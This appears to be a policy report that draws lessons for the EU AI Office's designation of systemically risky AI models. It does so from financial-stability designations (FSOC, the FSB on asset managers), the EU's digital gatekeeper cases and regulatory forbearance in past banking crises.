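The Office should give the evidence for each claim and the best evidence against it. FSOC's case against MetLife was weak at the equivalent of the fourth step, where it had to show that large exposures would lead to serious damage. An AI file could easily fail at the third step, because a test might show that the model writes working attack code without showing that attackers couldn't get such code another way.

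Rough numbers help here even if nobody believes them exactly. Suppose officials think the first claim is 80% likely to be true, and give the others 50%, 30% and 40%, each assuming that the earlier claims hold. The chance that the whole path holds is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 ≈ 4.8%.

Testing the third claim would be the best use of a week if the tests could settle it, because a positive result would raise the total to 16%. The file should also list which of the Act's duties would interrupt the path. Adversarial testing might improve the safeguards at the second step, but would do little for hospitals that are slow to update their software.

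The Commission can reasonably consider cost when deciding whether to use its discretion under Article 52(4), but it should leave cost out of its assessment under Annex XIII, which concerns a model's capabilities and impact. Otherwise, a doubtful estimate of compliance costs could distort the technical assessment. If the Commission publishes a method for either decision, it should follow that method or explain why it departed from it, since FSOC lost partly because it did neither.

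Comparing the model with similar ones that the Commission has left alone also helps show how much harm designation would prevent. Sullivan & Cromwell mentions, among the objections to designating single companies, that competitors could keep offering the same products without the extra costs. For an AI model, this is a safety problem as well as a complaint about fairness. Suppose designation would prevent €100 million of expected harm if nobody switched models. If 40% of the dangerous users would switch to an equally capable model outside the class, designation would prevent only €60 million. The Commission should then consider both models together, or explain why users would find the second one harder to misuse.

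The provider also needs to know how a designation could end. GE Capital could sell businesses and show FSOC the new figures. An AI company might remove a capability, restrict who can use it or strengthen the safeguards, and the decision should specify which of these changes could end the designation. FSOC's proposed 180 days for fixing a problem before designation would be too long for most AI cases, because a provider could release a new version, or the model's weights, well before then. A few weeks would be enough for a company to offer a specific change and the Office to test it.

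Finally, the file should record any dissent and the majority's answer to it. Woodall asked why policyholders across all of Prudential's insurance companies would leave at once, and readers of the decision can still judge whether the majority had a good reply. If the AI Office's cybersecurity specialist thought the distilled model added little to existing attack tools, the file should give that view in the specialist's own words, then the majority's response and the test result that would settle the disagreement. The provider's lawyers would certainly quote the dissent, but they would probably have found the same weakness anyway, and preparing the response would have made the Office think about it before the hearing.

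## Choosing between designating firms and regulating activities: the case of asset managers

Before an authority designates a firm, it has to decide whether the risk comes from that firm or from a practice many firms share. FSOC and its international counterparts faced this choice with asset managers, which invest other people's money through funds and individual accounts. Money and Banking's *Are Big Asset Managers Systemic?* asks whether any manager would still deserve designation if regulators dealt properly with the risky investment practices.

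Suppose one fund holds $60 billion of thinly traded corporate bonds and 40 smaller funds hold $5 billion each. In a bad week, investors withdraw 8% of their money from every fund, and the funds sell $20.8 billion of bonds to pay them. The large fund sells only $4.8 billion of that. If an authority designates the large fund and makes it hold enough cash to cover all its withdrawals, the other funds still sell $16 billion. A rule making all 41 funds hold cash for half of their withdrawals would cut sales further, to $10.4 billion.

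The answer changes if the large fund has borrowed heavily from five banks. Its failure could then damage those banks even if every other fund were healthy.

### The 2013 report and its critics

FSOC asked the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research to study the asset management industry, which managed about $53 trillion. The office's *Asset Management and Financial Stability* (September 2013) identified four weaknesses. Managers might crowd into the same risky assets, investors might all withdraw at once, funds might borrow too much, and a large management firm might itself get into trouble.

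The fourth was the main argument for designating firms. If a manager were in distress, clients might leave all its funds, and a new manager might be unwilling to take over complicated accounts during a crisis. Ten firms each managed more than $1 trillion. BlackRock, the largest, managed assets worth 149 times its own book value. That ratio is much less alarming than it would be for a bank, because a manager's clients bear the investment losses.

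The evidence about firms was limited. In 2008, for example, two Oppenheimer bond funds lost roughly 80% and 36% of their value, mainly through derivatives, and their manager had to support one of them. These losses showed that funds could take dangerous risks, but they didn't show that a manager's failure would spread through the financial system. The researchers also lacked public data on individually managed accounts, which held at least two-fifths of the assets US firms managed. They mostly left money market funds and hedge funds, which had caused more trouble in the past, to other studies.

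More than two dozen firms, lawyers and others sent letters criticizing the Office of Financial Research's report, according to American Banker's *Fidelity, BlackRock, PIMCO Criticize OFR Report, 'SIFI' Label*. An executive at the bond manager PIMCO wrote that the report's conclusions rested on inaccurate assumptions about how asset managers operate. Peirce and Greene (2013), in *Office of Financial Research Study Titled “Asset Management and Financial Stability*, objected that the office had not asked for public comment. CSFME's *FSOC takes heat from Congress over asset manager SIFI designation* reported that 41 members of Congress from both parties wanted FSOC to identify the risks precisely.

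These complaints were reasonable. But the researchers had recommended analysing the industry activity by activity and then adding up the results for each firm, and the critics tended to treat the study as a case for designation.

### Proposed thresholds for funds and managers

In January 2014 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, proposed a way to identify globally important funds. Their revised proposal, *Assessment Methodologies for Identifying Non-Bank Non-Insurer Global Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (March 2015), added asset managers.

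| Target | January 2014 | March 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary funds | $100 billion in net assets | Option 1: $30 billion in net assets and leverage of three times that, or $100 billion regardless of leverage. Option 2: $200 billion in gross assets, unless the fund isn't dominant in its markets |
| Hedge funds | $100 billion in net assets, or $400–600 billion in gross exposure | $400 billion in gross exposure, for all private funds |
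| Managers | None | $100 billion on the manager's own balance sheet, or perhaps $1 trillion of clients' money |

Gross exposure adds up all of a fund's positions, including derivatives, without letting opposite bets cancel out. Crossing a threshold would only have led national authorities to assess the fund more closely.

The first version left out managers because a fund is normally a separate legal entity, so the manager's creditors can't claim the fund's assets. The Financial Stability Board also noted that an average of 291 US mutual funds closed each year from 2000 to 2012 without a systemic effect. This suggests that ordinary closures pose little systemic risk, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if a very large fund had to sell in a panic.

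The revised version put more emphasis on leverage, as many respondents had asked. However, US mutual funds must hold assets worth at least three times their bank debt. A fund with $30 billion in net assets could therefore borrow at most $15 billion, which would bring its total assets to 1.5 times its net assets. Such a fund could not have met the leverage test in option 1, so only the $100 billion test could have applied to it.

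The FSB and IOSCO also admitted that most research on market contagion looked at funds as a group. They asked respondents when a single fund might cause contagion in a way that differed from the behaviour of the whole industry, but they had already proposed thresholds for single funds.

### From firms to activities

FSOC had changed direction by then. On 31 July 2014, it told its staff to focus on industry-wide products and activities, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting July 31, 2014* (2014). In December, FSOC's *Notice Seeking Comment on Asset Management Products and Activities* (2014) asked about withdrawals, leverage, operations and the closure of failing funds and managers.

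In June 2015, IOSCO's board decided that a review of activities should come before further work on designation methods. The FSB agreed in July to "wait to finalise" the methods. This was formally a postponement, because the FSB planned to return to any risks from individual firms that market-wide rules couldn't address. It appears never to have finished the methods.

Regulators did adopt rules for activities. The SEC approved new rules for money market funds in July 2014. FSOC's 2016 review found risks in funds that promised quick withdrawals while holding hard-to-sell assets, and in heavily leveraged hedge funds. Mondaq's *US Financial Stability Oversight Council Focuses on Asset Management Products and Activities* reported that FSOC still thought regulators had too little data to judge the size of these risks. FSOC largely left further action to the SEC, which later that year limited mutual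 funds' illiquid investments to 15% of their assets. In January 2017 the FSB published recommendations on liquidity, leverage, operational risk and securities lending.

### Did lobbying decide the matter?

The case for regulating activities was strong. Asset managers act as agents for their clients and seldom risk much of their own money. Many funds can hold the same assets, so rules for one manager leave the others free to sell. A former Federal Reserve lawyer argued in Financial Planning's *SEC Fights Back Against Asset Manager 'SIFI' Label* that designating a manager might even cause the withdrawals regulators feared.

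There were also good arguments for designation. The industry was so concentrated that designating a few firms would have covered much of it. According to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Why SIFI Designation Is Not the Answer to Possible Herding Behavior*, designating BlackRock, Fidelity and Vanguard would put 63.9% of US managers' assets under Federal Reserve regulation, apparently counting assets the Fed already regulated. Some managers also sell pricing services and risk-management software to other financial firms. If one of these services failed, a rule about fund withdrawals wouldn't help its customers.

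The industry lobbied heavily. Four of FSOC's ten voting members could block a designation. Bloomberg's *BlackRock to Pimco Lobby Slows U.S. Move Toward Funds Oversight* described executives visiting even the credit union regulator, who had a vote. BlackRock set out to meet representatives of every voting member. Two unnamed people familiar with the process said lobbying was one reason FSOC had slowed down.

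Some officials acknowledged the industry's influence. In *IOSCO and FSB's work on asset management and liquidity*, Medcraft (2015) told a fund industry audience that its advocacy had helped change the international debate. Medcraft chaired IOSCO, which had itself pushed the FSB to look at activities first. *Shape-shifters, chameleons and recognitional politics*, a study of BlackRock's campaign from 2008 to 2018, quotes FSOC as acknowledging that industry participants at a 2014 conference had "helped shape the Council's approach". The study counted more than 100 BlackRock publications, compared with just over 40 policy papers from five regulatory bodies. It argues that BlackRock influenced how regulators saw the industry without capturing them in the usual sense.

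This proves that the industry had access and some influence, but not that FSOC would have designated a manager without that influence. The Treasury's researchers had favoured an activity-based analysis before most of the lobbying over their report, and the FSB had asked about that approach in its first consultation. Securities regulators also had a reason to resist designation, because it would have given bank regulators more power over firms that securities regulators supervised. And FSOC designated MetLife five months after it changed course on asset managers, so a large company's opposition wasn't always enough to prevent designation.

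We also can't conclude from the record that FSOC and the FSB turned from firms to activities because the arguments for doing so were better. Neither had published an assessment of any particular manager before the change. They had good reasons to look at activities first, but they never showed that regulating activities would leave no firm in need of designation.

### March 2020

In 2015 Medcraft reported that an FSB committee had concluded that large withdrawals from bond funds might not happen even in an adverse scenario. The committee also thought that sales by open-ended funds, which let investors withdraw regularly, were unlikely to cause a systemic event on their own.

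In March 2020, as the pandemic began, investors withdrew $125 billion from prime money market funds, which lend mainly to banks and companies (BNN Bloomberg, 2020). Prime funds open to large institutions lost about 30% of their assets in two weeks. US bond mutual funds lost roughly $250 billion that month, or around 5% of their assets.

Central banks bought assets, lent to dealers and set up support for money market funds. The Financial Stability Board's *Holistic Review of the March Market Turmoil* (2020) concluded that the stress would very probably have become much worse without this help. It found that some open-ended funds had problems similar to those of money market funds, though less severe. But it also blamed the stress on leveraged investors and foreign holders selling US government bonds, and on dealers who were unable or unwilling to buy.

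For the fund industry, the Investment Company Institute's *ICI President and CEO Eric J. Pan Responds to Release* (2020) described the shock as first and foremost a health crisis, which affected every part of the financial system. According to Markets Media, IOSCO noted that all the money market funds concerned had paid their investors without charging fees or suspending withdrawals, but it still saw a need for reform. These payments are weak evidence of the funds' strength, since central banks were supporting the markets in which the funds had to sell.

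Critics of the industry saw the rescue as evidence that asset managers depended on public support without the supervision that banks accept in return. They have a point about the support, and Medcraft and others had probably been too relaxed about withdrawals. But the strain affected many funds and dealers at once, and no large manager failed, so the episode is better evidence for stronger rules on activities than for designating BlackRock.

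March 2020 also showed how a market-wide rule can go wrong. Under the SEC's 2014 rules, a money market fund could charge a fee or suspend withdrawals once its easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. This gave investors a reason to leave as a fund approached 30%. IOSCO thought parts of the rules might have accelerated withdrawals, and in 2023 the SEC removed the link between the 30% threshold and these restrictions. A badly designed activity rule can make investors in every fund run at the same time, while the effect of a bad designation is limited to one firm.

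The crisis didn't revive designation. Insurance Journal's *Treasury Secretary Yellen Says ‘Systemic’ Tag May Not be Right* (2021) reports that Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said in March 2021 that designation might not be the right tool for asset managers, although FSOC would still examine the risks. In its response to FSOC's latest proposal, BlackRock (2026) made much the same argument as before, that managers differ fundamentally from firms that invest through their own balance sheets.

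### The end of the global insurer list

For insurers, the FSB dropped a list it already had. It named nine global systemically important insurers in 2013, including AIG, MetLife and Prudential Financial, and published its last list in 2016. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors then developed a framework that applies to many more companies and covers risky activities as well as individual insurers. The FSB suspended the list at the start of 2020, when the framework took effect, and discontinued it in December 2022.

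The FSB kept the option of publicly naming an insurer as systemically important, and it set a review of the new approach for November 2025. Supervisors also continued to collect data on the largest insurers. This makes the decision easier to defend than the one on asset managers, because supervisors can still notice if one insurer becomes unusually dangerous. A useful review would check whether they had noticed any such insurer and what they had done about it.

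### Models, providers and practices

With AI, the source of a risk may be a single model, its provider or a practice common to many companies.

The case for designating an individual model is stronger than it was for designating an asset manager. A model that is unusually good at cyberattacks could do serious harm alone, while a fund can usually disrupt a large market only if many others sell at the same time. A fund's investors also agree to bear its losses, but a hospital hit by a cyberattack may have no connection with the model's provider.

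Sometimes the risk comes from how the provider operates rather than from a particular model. A company with poor security, for example, could have the weights of all five of its models stolen at once. If the Commission designates only the most capable model, the resulting security duties protect the other four only where they share its systems. The AI Office should then check whether any of those four also meet the criteria, and raise the company's general security with it directly.

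Releasing weights is an activity, and designating one model may achieve little if nine companies have released similar ones. A rule requiring tests before release would cover all nine, provided it took effect before they released their models.

Running autonomous agents is also a shared practice. The danger often depends on what a customer allows the agent to do, such as making payments without approval. A bank could switch models and keep the same permissions. Rules that limit an agent's permissions, require records of its actions and let someone stop it would apply whichever model the bank used.

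Finding someone to write such rules is difficult. FSOC could leave fund activities to the SEC, which already regulated them, but the SEC still took 20 months to adopt money market rules after FSOC proposed reforms in November 2012. Some practices involving AI have no comparable regulator to which the AI Office could leave them, and the Commission would probably need new legislation for some of them. In those cases, regulating activities first would mean taking no action on a dangerous model for years.

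### Testing whether designation moves the risk

An official can make a rough comparison by estimating three quantities. Let w be the share of the expected harm that comes through the model, d the part of it that the extra duties would prevent, and m the part of the prevented harm that would return because users switched to other models. Designation then prevents

w × d × (1 − m)

of the total harm. The figures below are invented.

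| | A distilled model with rare cyberattack skills | One of many models used to run agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harm through this model (w) | 70% | 15% |
| Part the duties would prevent (d) | 60% | 60% |
| Part that returns through other models (m) | 20% | 50% |
| Harm prevented by designation | 34% | 4.5% |
| Harm prevented by a rule for the practice | 10% | 20% |

An official who can't estimate these figures can usually answer four simpler questions:

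1. If the model disappeared tomorrow, would most of the harm disappear with it?
2. Would dangerous users need months to find a substitute?
3. Do the duties that follow designation affect the step that causes the harm?
4. Does the danger come mainly from what the model can do, and not from how customers set it up?

If the answer to all four questions is clearly yes, there is a good case for designating the model. If only the second answer is no, the AI Office should assess the substitutes at the same time. If the duties wouldn't affect the harmful step, designation is the wrong tool, even for a very dangerous model. A no to the first or last question suggests making a rule for the practice instead.

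If the rule is two years away, the Commission may have to designate a model that meets the legal criteria in the meantime, even if this prevents only part of the harm. It should say which practice it wants to regulate and set a date for reporting progress on the rule, so that the designation doesn't become an excuse for not writing the rule.

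## Investigating and deciding when thresholds are not met: the EU's digital gatekeeper cases

The European Commission has already used its judgment under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) to designate three digital services that did not meet a numeric threshold: Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS, and the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft. The DMA regulates "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses depend on to reach customers. Gatekeepers must make it easier for users to switch to competitors, among other duties, and risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

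### The power in Article 3(8)

Article 3 of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) sets three conditions for designating a company as a gatekeeper. It presumes that a company meets these conditions if it reaches certain numerical thresholds.

| Condition | Numbers that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | €7.5 billion of EU turnover in each of the last three years, or an average market value of €75 billion in the last year, with the same service in at least three member states |
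| A service that is an important gateway between businesses and end users | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| An entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | Both user numbers reached in each of the last three years |

Under Article 3(8), the Commission must also designate a company that misses some of these numbers if it still meets all three conditions. To decide this, the Commission considers whichever of the following factors are relevant:

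- the company's size and position
- the number of business users and end users
- network effects and advantages from data
- benefits of scale and scope
- lock-in, including the cost of switching
- a conglomerate structure or vertical integration (owning several stages of production)
- other structural features of the business or service

Like the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act, these factors have no weights. But they are easier to use, because each is evidence for or against one of three stated conditions. An official applying Annex XIII can judge the criteria only against the general idea of equivalence to the most advanced models.

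### How a market investigation works

The Commission has to investigate before it uses Article 3(8). Article 17 and the surrounding provisions set out the steps:

1. The Commission adopts an opening decision that gives the date, the issue and the purpose of the investigation.
2. It collects evidence. It can demand documents, data, algorithms and information about tests, interview people who agree to it, and inspect premises.
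3. It sends the company its preliminary findings, if possible within six months of the opening.
4. The company examines the file and replies in writing.
5. The Commission consults a committee of national representatives, whose opinion doesn't bind it, and adopts a decision. It aims to do this within 12 months of the opening.
6. A designated company has six months to comply.

The law only requires the Commission to "endeavour" to meet the two time targets. The law is stricter with companies that try to delay a case. If a company below the thresholds seriously and persistently fails to cooperate, the Commission can designate that company using the facts it already has. The AI Act has no similar rule for designating models.

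The Commission can also impose lighter duties on a company that doesn't yet have an entrenched position but soon will. The AI Act doesn't offer this option either, so the provider of a model that barely qualifies has the same duties as the provider of the most dangerous one.

### iPadOS: one number narrowly missed

The Commission opened the iPadOS investigation on 5 September 2023, the same day it designated Apple for the iPhone's operating system, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates Apple's iPadOS under the Digital Markets Act*. It was the first investigation of this kind.

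iPadOS had eleven times the required number of business users, or about 110,000. Its end users were close to the threshold, and the Commission expected their number to rise, as *EU Commission designates iPadOS as gatekeeper* reported. The Commission also found that Apple used its other products and services to discourage people from leaving iPadOS, and that businesses stayed because so many attractive customers used it.

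This was a fairly easy case because Apple missed one number by a small margin, and that number directly measures how many people a business can reach through the service. Being close to the AI Act's compute threshold is much weaker evidence of what a model can do. The expected growth in users was also a forecast that anyone could later check, and outsiders could judge it more easily if the Commission published how many users iPadOS actually reached.

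The Commission announced the designation on 29 April 2024, after less than eight months, and Apple had until late October to comply, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Apple has challenged other parts of its designation in court, but none of its pending cases listed in the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concerns iPadOS.

### Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services

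Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure are cloud services, which rent out computing power and storage. According to Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, they had avoided designation because they mostly sell to companies under large contracts, which makes individual users hard to count. Kirkwood puts their shares of the world market at about 28% and 21%.

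The Commission opened investigations into both services on 18 November 2025. RTÉ noted that this came amid tensions with President Trump over EU technology rules. The Commission worked in a joint team with the Dutch competition authority and questioned customers, other cloud providers and software companies.

On 25 June 2026, the European Commission sent Amazon and Microsoft its preliminary findings, about five weeks after the six-month target. The Commission acknowledged in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) that neither service met the numeric thresholds. But both had large turnover, had apparently invested far more than their competitors, and were costly to leave. Their AI tools had also become decisive for many customers choosing a cloud provider. Amazon replied publicly that designation risked "deterring European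 investment and innovation" (ITPro, *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks ‘deterring European investment and innovation’*).

The Commission designated both services on 8 December 2026, 20 days after the 12-month target. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, Amazon and Microsoft were the two largest cloud providers in the EU and had led the market for nearly two decades. Many businesses depended on them, and their proprietary technology made switching difficult.

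Amazon said it would go to court, and Microsoft criticised the Commission for ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud, according to *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026). Microsoft's objection deserves an answer, even though it doesn't show that Azure is not a gateway. Google Cloud has about 14% of the world market, two-thirds of Azure's share, and Article 3(8) requires the Commission to consider foreseeable developments. The Commission's summary of the decision doesn't explain why it stopped at two companies.

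A more serious weakness is that the Commission designated the services before establishing whether the DMA's duties suit them. Kirkwood notes that few of these duties were written with cloud services in mind, although those on switching software and moving data should help. The Commission is examining this question in a third investigation, opened on the same day as the other two. Its report is due by 18 May 2027, three weeks before Amazon and Microsoft have to comply.

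The evidence about dependence is the most useful part of the cloud cases for AI. The Commission could ask similar questions about switching to the phone maker, several banks and health service that share the modest model. But Annex XIII doesn't list lock-in, so their answers could only support a finding about the model's impact on the market.

### Apple Ads and Apple Maps: above the numbers but not designated

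On 27 November 2025, Apple notified the Commission that Apple Ads and Apple Maps had passed the thresholds, but argued that neither was an important gateway. The Commission agreed on 5 February 2026. It found that relatively few people in the EU used Apple Maps and that Apple Ads had "very limited scale" in online advertising, according to The Brussels Times' *Low usage of Apple Ads, Maps spares firm extra EU regulatory scrutiny*.

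The Commission did not designate Apple Maps, which had at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, but it did designate iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system, which had fewer. Both decisions are reasonable if businesses can easily reach customers without Apple Maps but not without iPadOS. They also show that the Commission uses judgment to exempt services that meet the user threshold as well as to designate services that don't.

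But Apple Ads and Apple Maps were above the thresholds. The Commission appears to have designated every service it has investigated under Article 3(8). It may open only strong cases, or officials may find it hard to drop a case they have announced, but three designations are too few to tell.

A decision not to designate can also be challenged in court, as the browser company Opera did when the Commission chose not to designate Microsoft for its Edge browser. Opera could do this because it knew about the decision, but an AI provider's competitors might not know about a similar one.

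### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which deals with risks such as illegal content and harm to minors, relies much more on a numeric threshold. A platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU belongs to the strictest class. The Commission doesn't have to show that businesses depend on it or that its users are locked in.

The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, together with Reddit and Roblox. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that OpenAI had reported an average of 159 million monthly users for the six months to March. OpenAI can't have published that average before the period ended, so the designation came at most five months after publication. The average was three and a half times the threshold of 45 million users, which suggests that ChatGPT had passed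 the threshold well before then.

Even here, the Commission had to use some judgment to decide what kind of service ChatGPT was. It classified the chatbot as a search engine, although ChatGPT writes answers instead of only listing web pages. Officials applying a user threshold still have to decide which users to count and for which type of service.

The designation applies to ChatGPT as a service and doesn't classify its underlying models under the AI Act. The service stays designated if OpenAI replaces the model, which makes the DSA less sensitive to the pace of AI development.

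### Speed, openness and reasons

The table compares the time each decision took.

| Case | Start | Decision | Days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPadOS | Investigation opened, 5 September 2023 | 29 April 2024 | 237 | Designated |
| AWS and Azure | Investigations opened, 18 November 2025 | 8 December 2026 | 385 | Designated |
| Apple Ads and Apple Maps | Apple's notification, 27 November 2025 | 5 February 2026 | 70 | Not designated |
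| Meta's Marketplace | Meta's request for removal, 5 March 2024 | 23 April 2025 | 414 | Removed, with fewer than 10,000 business users |
| ChatGPT (DSA) | End of the period counted, March 2026 | 31 August 2026 | About 153 | Designated |

The Apple Ads and Maps decision was the fastest and the only one with a firm deadline. The Commission had 45 working days to accept Apple's arguments, reject them or open an investigation. Article 52 of the AI Act has no such deadline, so an AI case could be quicker than any of these cases or continue indefinitely.

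The DMA process is also more transparent. The Commission has to adopt a formal decision to open a case, and it announced the cloud investigations, the preliminary findings and the result. Article 52 of the AI Act doesn't require the Commission to announce an investigation or publish its reasons.

Under the DMA, a company can see its own file, but outsiders often can't. A lawyer for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, asked in a personal capacity for documents about ByteDance's designation, and the Commission refused. The EU's General Court dismissed the lawyer's challenge in February 2026. The Commission's summary of the cloud decisions also omits the market shares and turnover behind its findings, so a competitor couldn't use it to predict how the Commission would treat it.

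Apple's and Meta's court challenges to their early designations were still pending in May 2026, more than two years after they began. If an AI case took as long, the model could be withdrawn before the court ruled. The provider's only useful chance to correct a mistake would then be its reply to the draft decision.

### A timetable for an AI designation

The Commission could adapt the DMA's steps to AI and finish an ordinary case in 13 weeks:

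| Stage | What the AI Office does | Time | End of week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Decides whether an alert or its own evidence justifies a case | 2 weeks | 2 |
| Opening | Tells the provider which model, reference model and tests it will use, and obtains documents and access | 2 weeks | 4 |
| Testing | Tests both models under the same conditions, then has three officials assess the results separately | 4 weeks | 8 |
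| Draft decision | Sends the provider its findings, the evidence and the possible ways to avoid designation | 1 week | 9 |
| Reply | Hears the provider, tests any change it offers, and repeats the comparison if a stronger leading model has appeared | 3 weeks | 12 |
| Decision | Prepares the Commission's decision to designate the model or close the case, with published reasons | 1 week | 13 |

The Office should normally keep the opening of an investigation confidential, unlike under the DMA, because publicity is more dangerous for a small AI company than for Amazon. It can publish its reasons at the end, including when it closes the case.

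Three weeks is a short time for a reply compared with the more than five months Amazon and Microsoft had between the preliminary findings and the decision. But the AI provider would know the tests from week 4 and would be answering questions about one model, not a whole market. If the repeated comparison produced new evidence against the provider, the Office should add a week for a response. A provider shouldn't gain time by withholding documents, so the Office could proceed with tests of the public version.

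The staffing looks feasible. If each case occupied four officials for 13 weeks, and a quarter of the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit worked on designations, the unit could handle two cases at a time, or eight a year. It couldn't handle twenty, so the screening stage has to reject weak cases.

The Office needs a faster route when a provider that already sells access to its model is about to release the weights. It could spend one week on screening and documents, two on testing only the dangerous capability, one on the provider's reply and one on the decision. It should then complete the ordinary tests within three months and end the designation if they don't support it. The provider would have little time to defend itself, so the Office should use this route only when waiting would make the duties largely pointless.

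### Whether the timetable is fast enough

Suppose a model stays in use for L days before its provider replaces it. If the Office first suspects a problem d days after release and then needs t days to reach a decision, the extra duties apply for this share of the model's life:

1 − (d + t) / L.

The table is based on the assumptions that the Office notices the problem after 30 days and that the duties apply as soon as the Commission informs the provider, as they do under the AI Act.

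| Time to decide | Model replaced after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud cases, 385 days | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| iPadOS, 237 days | 0% | 27% | 63% |
| Proposed ordinary route, 91 days | 34% | 67% | 83% |
| Proposed fast route, 35 days | 64% | 82% | 91% |

A year-long investigation was tolerable for cloud services that had led their market for nearly two decades. At the same speed, the Commission would designate many AI models only after they had been replaced. Hobbhahn and colleagues advise updating the capability cut-off every six months, which suggests that the first two columns are the relevant ones for leading models. Even the ordinary route would then leave a model undesignated for between a third and two-thirds of its life.

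These figures are too pessimistic in one respect, because a replaced model doesn't always disappear. Some business customers keep using an old version, and nobody can recall downloaded weights. For an open-weight model, the important date is therefore when the weights are released, not when a successor arrives.

The Office can also avoid starting again for every new version. Further training by the same provider counts as part of the same model, so a designation should normally continue to apply to an updated version. A newly trained successor needs its own decision, but the Office could reuse the reference model, the tests and much of the file, and spend two weeks on testing instead of four. The opening notice should ask whether the provider plans to release a successor within six months. If one is due in week 10, it may be better to request early access and test both models together.

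## Recognising and preventing failure to act

A quick timetable helps only if the AI Office opens a case. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to use its power to designate a model and doesn't require it to explain why it hasn't. FSOC's designations committee went more than four years without meeting. Forbearance is a supervisor's failure to use a power when the known facts call for it, so it doesn't include waiting a week for a test result or closing a weak case.

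### Why officials wait

Needless designations draw complaints much faster than missed ones, which gives officials a reason to wait.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. If the official designates it, there is an 80% chance that the designation was needless, and the provider will say so. If the official does nothing, blame follows only if the model is dangerous, the harm is visible and someone traces it back to the missed decision. If the chance of the last two is 10%, the chance of blame is

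0.2 × 0.1 = 2%.

An official who cared only about blame would prefer to wait unless a missed designation brought more than 40 times as much blame as a needless one. Under the invented costs used earlier, designation was worthwhile for the public as a whole at any probability above 0.5%.

An official who has already delayed has a further reason to keep waiting, because acting late draws attention to the delay. Boot and Thakor (1993), in *Self-Interested Bank Regulation*, model a regulator whose skill at monitoring banks the public cannot observe. Closing a bank reveals that it became unsound under the regulator's supervision. A regulator who cares about reputation therefore closes banks later than the public interest requires, and banks that expect this take more risk. The model shows that delay can occur without bribery or laziness, but not how common it is. In an AI case, a designation in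 October based on test results from March would lead people to ask why the Office had not acted sooner.

Companies also pressure regulators before a decision. In 1987, examiners in San Francisco recommended that the government take over Lincoln Savings, a California lender. Its owner complained about the examiners, and five US senators met the regulators. Lincoln stayed open until 1989, and its failure cost taxpayers about $3 billion.

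Incomplete evidence is a better reason to wait, but it is always available. Waiting another month makes sense only when

(chance that new evidence shows the model is harmless) × (cost of a needless designation) > (expected preventable harm during the month).

Suppose a test due next month has a 40% chance of clearing the model, and a needless designation would cost €20 million. Waiting for the result saves an expected €8 million. If each month of delay causes €5 million of expected harm, the Office should wait. Waiting a second month with no new test planned would save nothing and cause the public another €5 million of expected harm.

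### What delay cost in banking

The American savings and loan crisis is the standard example of regulators failing to act. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, had lent money for decades at fixed rates. When interest rates rose around 1980, they had to pay depositors more than they earned on old mortgages, and many became insolvent. Regulators lowered the capital requirement from 5% to 3% and loosened the accounting rules, which let many insolvent thrifts stay open.

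Federal Reserve History's *Savings and Loan Crisis* puts the cost of paying off the depositors of failed thrifts at around $25 billion in 1983. The thrifts' insurance fund had only $6 billion, so closing them would have forced the government to admit that the fund was bankrupt. *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (Curry and Shibut, 2000) puts the final cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid $124 billion.

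The difference between those figures overstates the cost of delay. Some thrifts recovered when interest rates fell, and others failed because of later property loans, although delay gave them time to make those loans. The Congressional Budget Office (1991) tried to isolate the cost of delay in *The Cost of Forbearance During the Thrift Crisis* and estimated it at about $66 billion in 1990 dollars. That estimate depends on an assumption about when regulators could have closed each thrift.

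Brown and Dinç (2011), in *Too Many to Fail?*, studied bank failures in 21 emerging markets in the 1990s and found that governments were less likely to take over or close a failing bank when the rest of the banking sector was weak. The effect was stronger for larger banks and for governments with large budget deficits. Their statistical model separated government takeovers and closures from other ways a bank can disappear.

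There can be good reasons for this pattern, since a government in a crisis may find no healthy buyer and may fear a wider panic. But Brown and Dinç still found the effect after controlling for financial crises and several such concerns. The same could happen with AI. If twenty models below the threshold were equally worrying, designating one would immediately raise the question of why the other nineteen had not been designated, and the AI Office could handle only about eight cases a year on the earlier staffing estimate. Officials might therefore be most reluctant to start when the problem was most widespread.

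### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023, the day after customers withdrew $42 billion. The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (April 2023) counted 31 open findings (written demands to fix a weakness) when the bank failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had therefore noticed many problems but were slow to escalate them.

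| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | Noted weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in three yearly examinations, without issuing a finding |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on how the bank planned for a shortage of cash |
| August 2022 | Lowered the bank's management rating and began preparing an informal enforcement agreement |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on interest-rate risk |
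| March 2023 | Had still not completed the agreement, about seven months later, or a planned downgrade for interest-rate risk |

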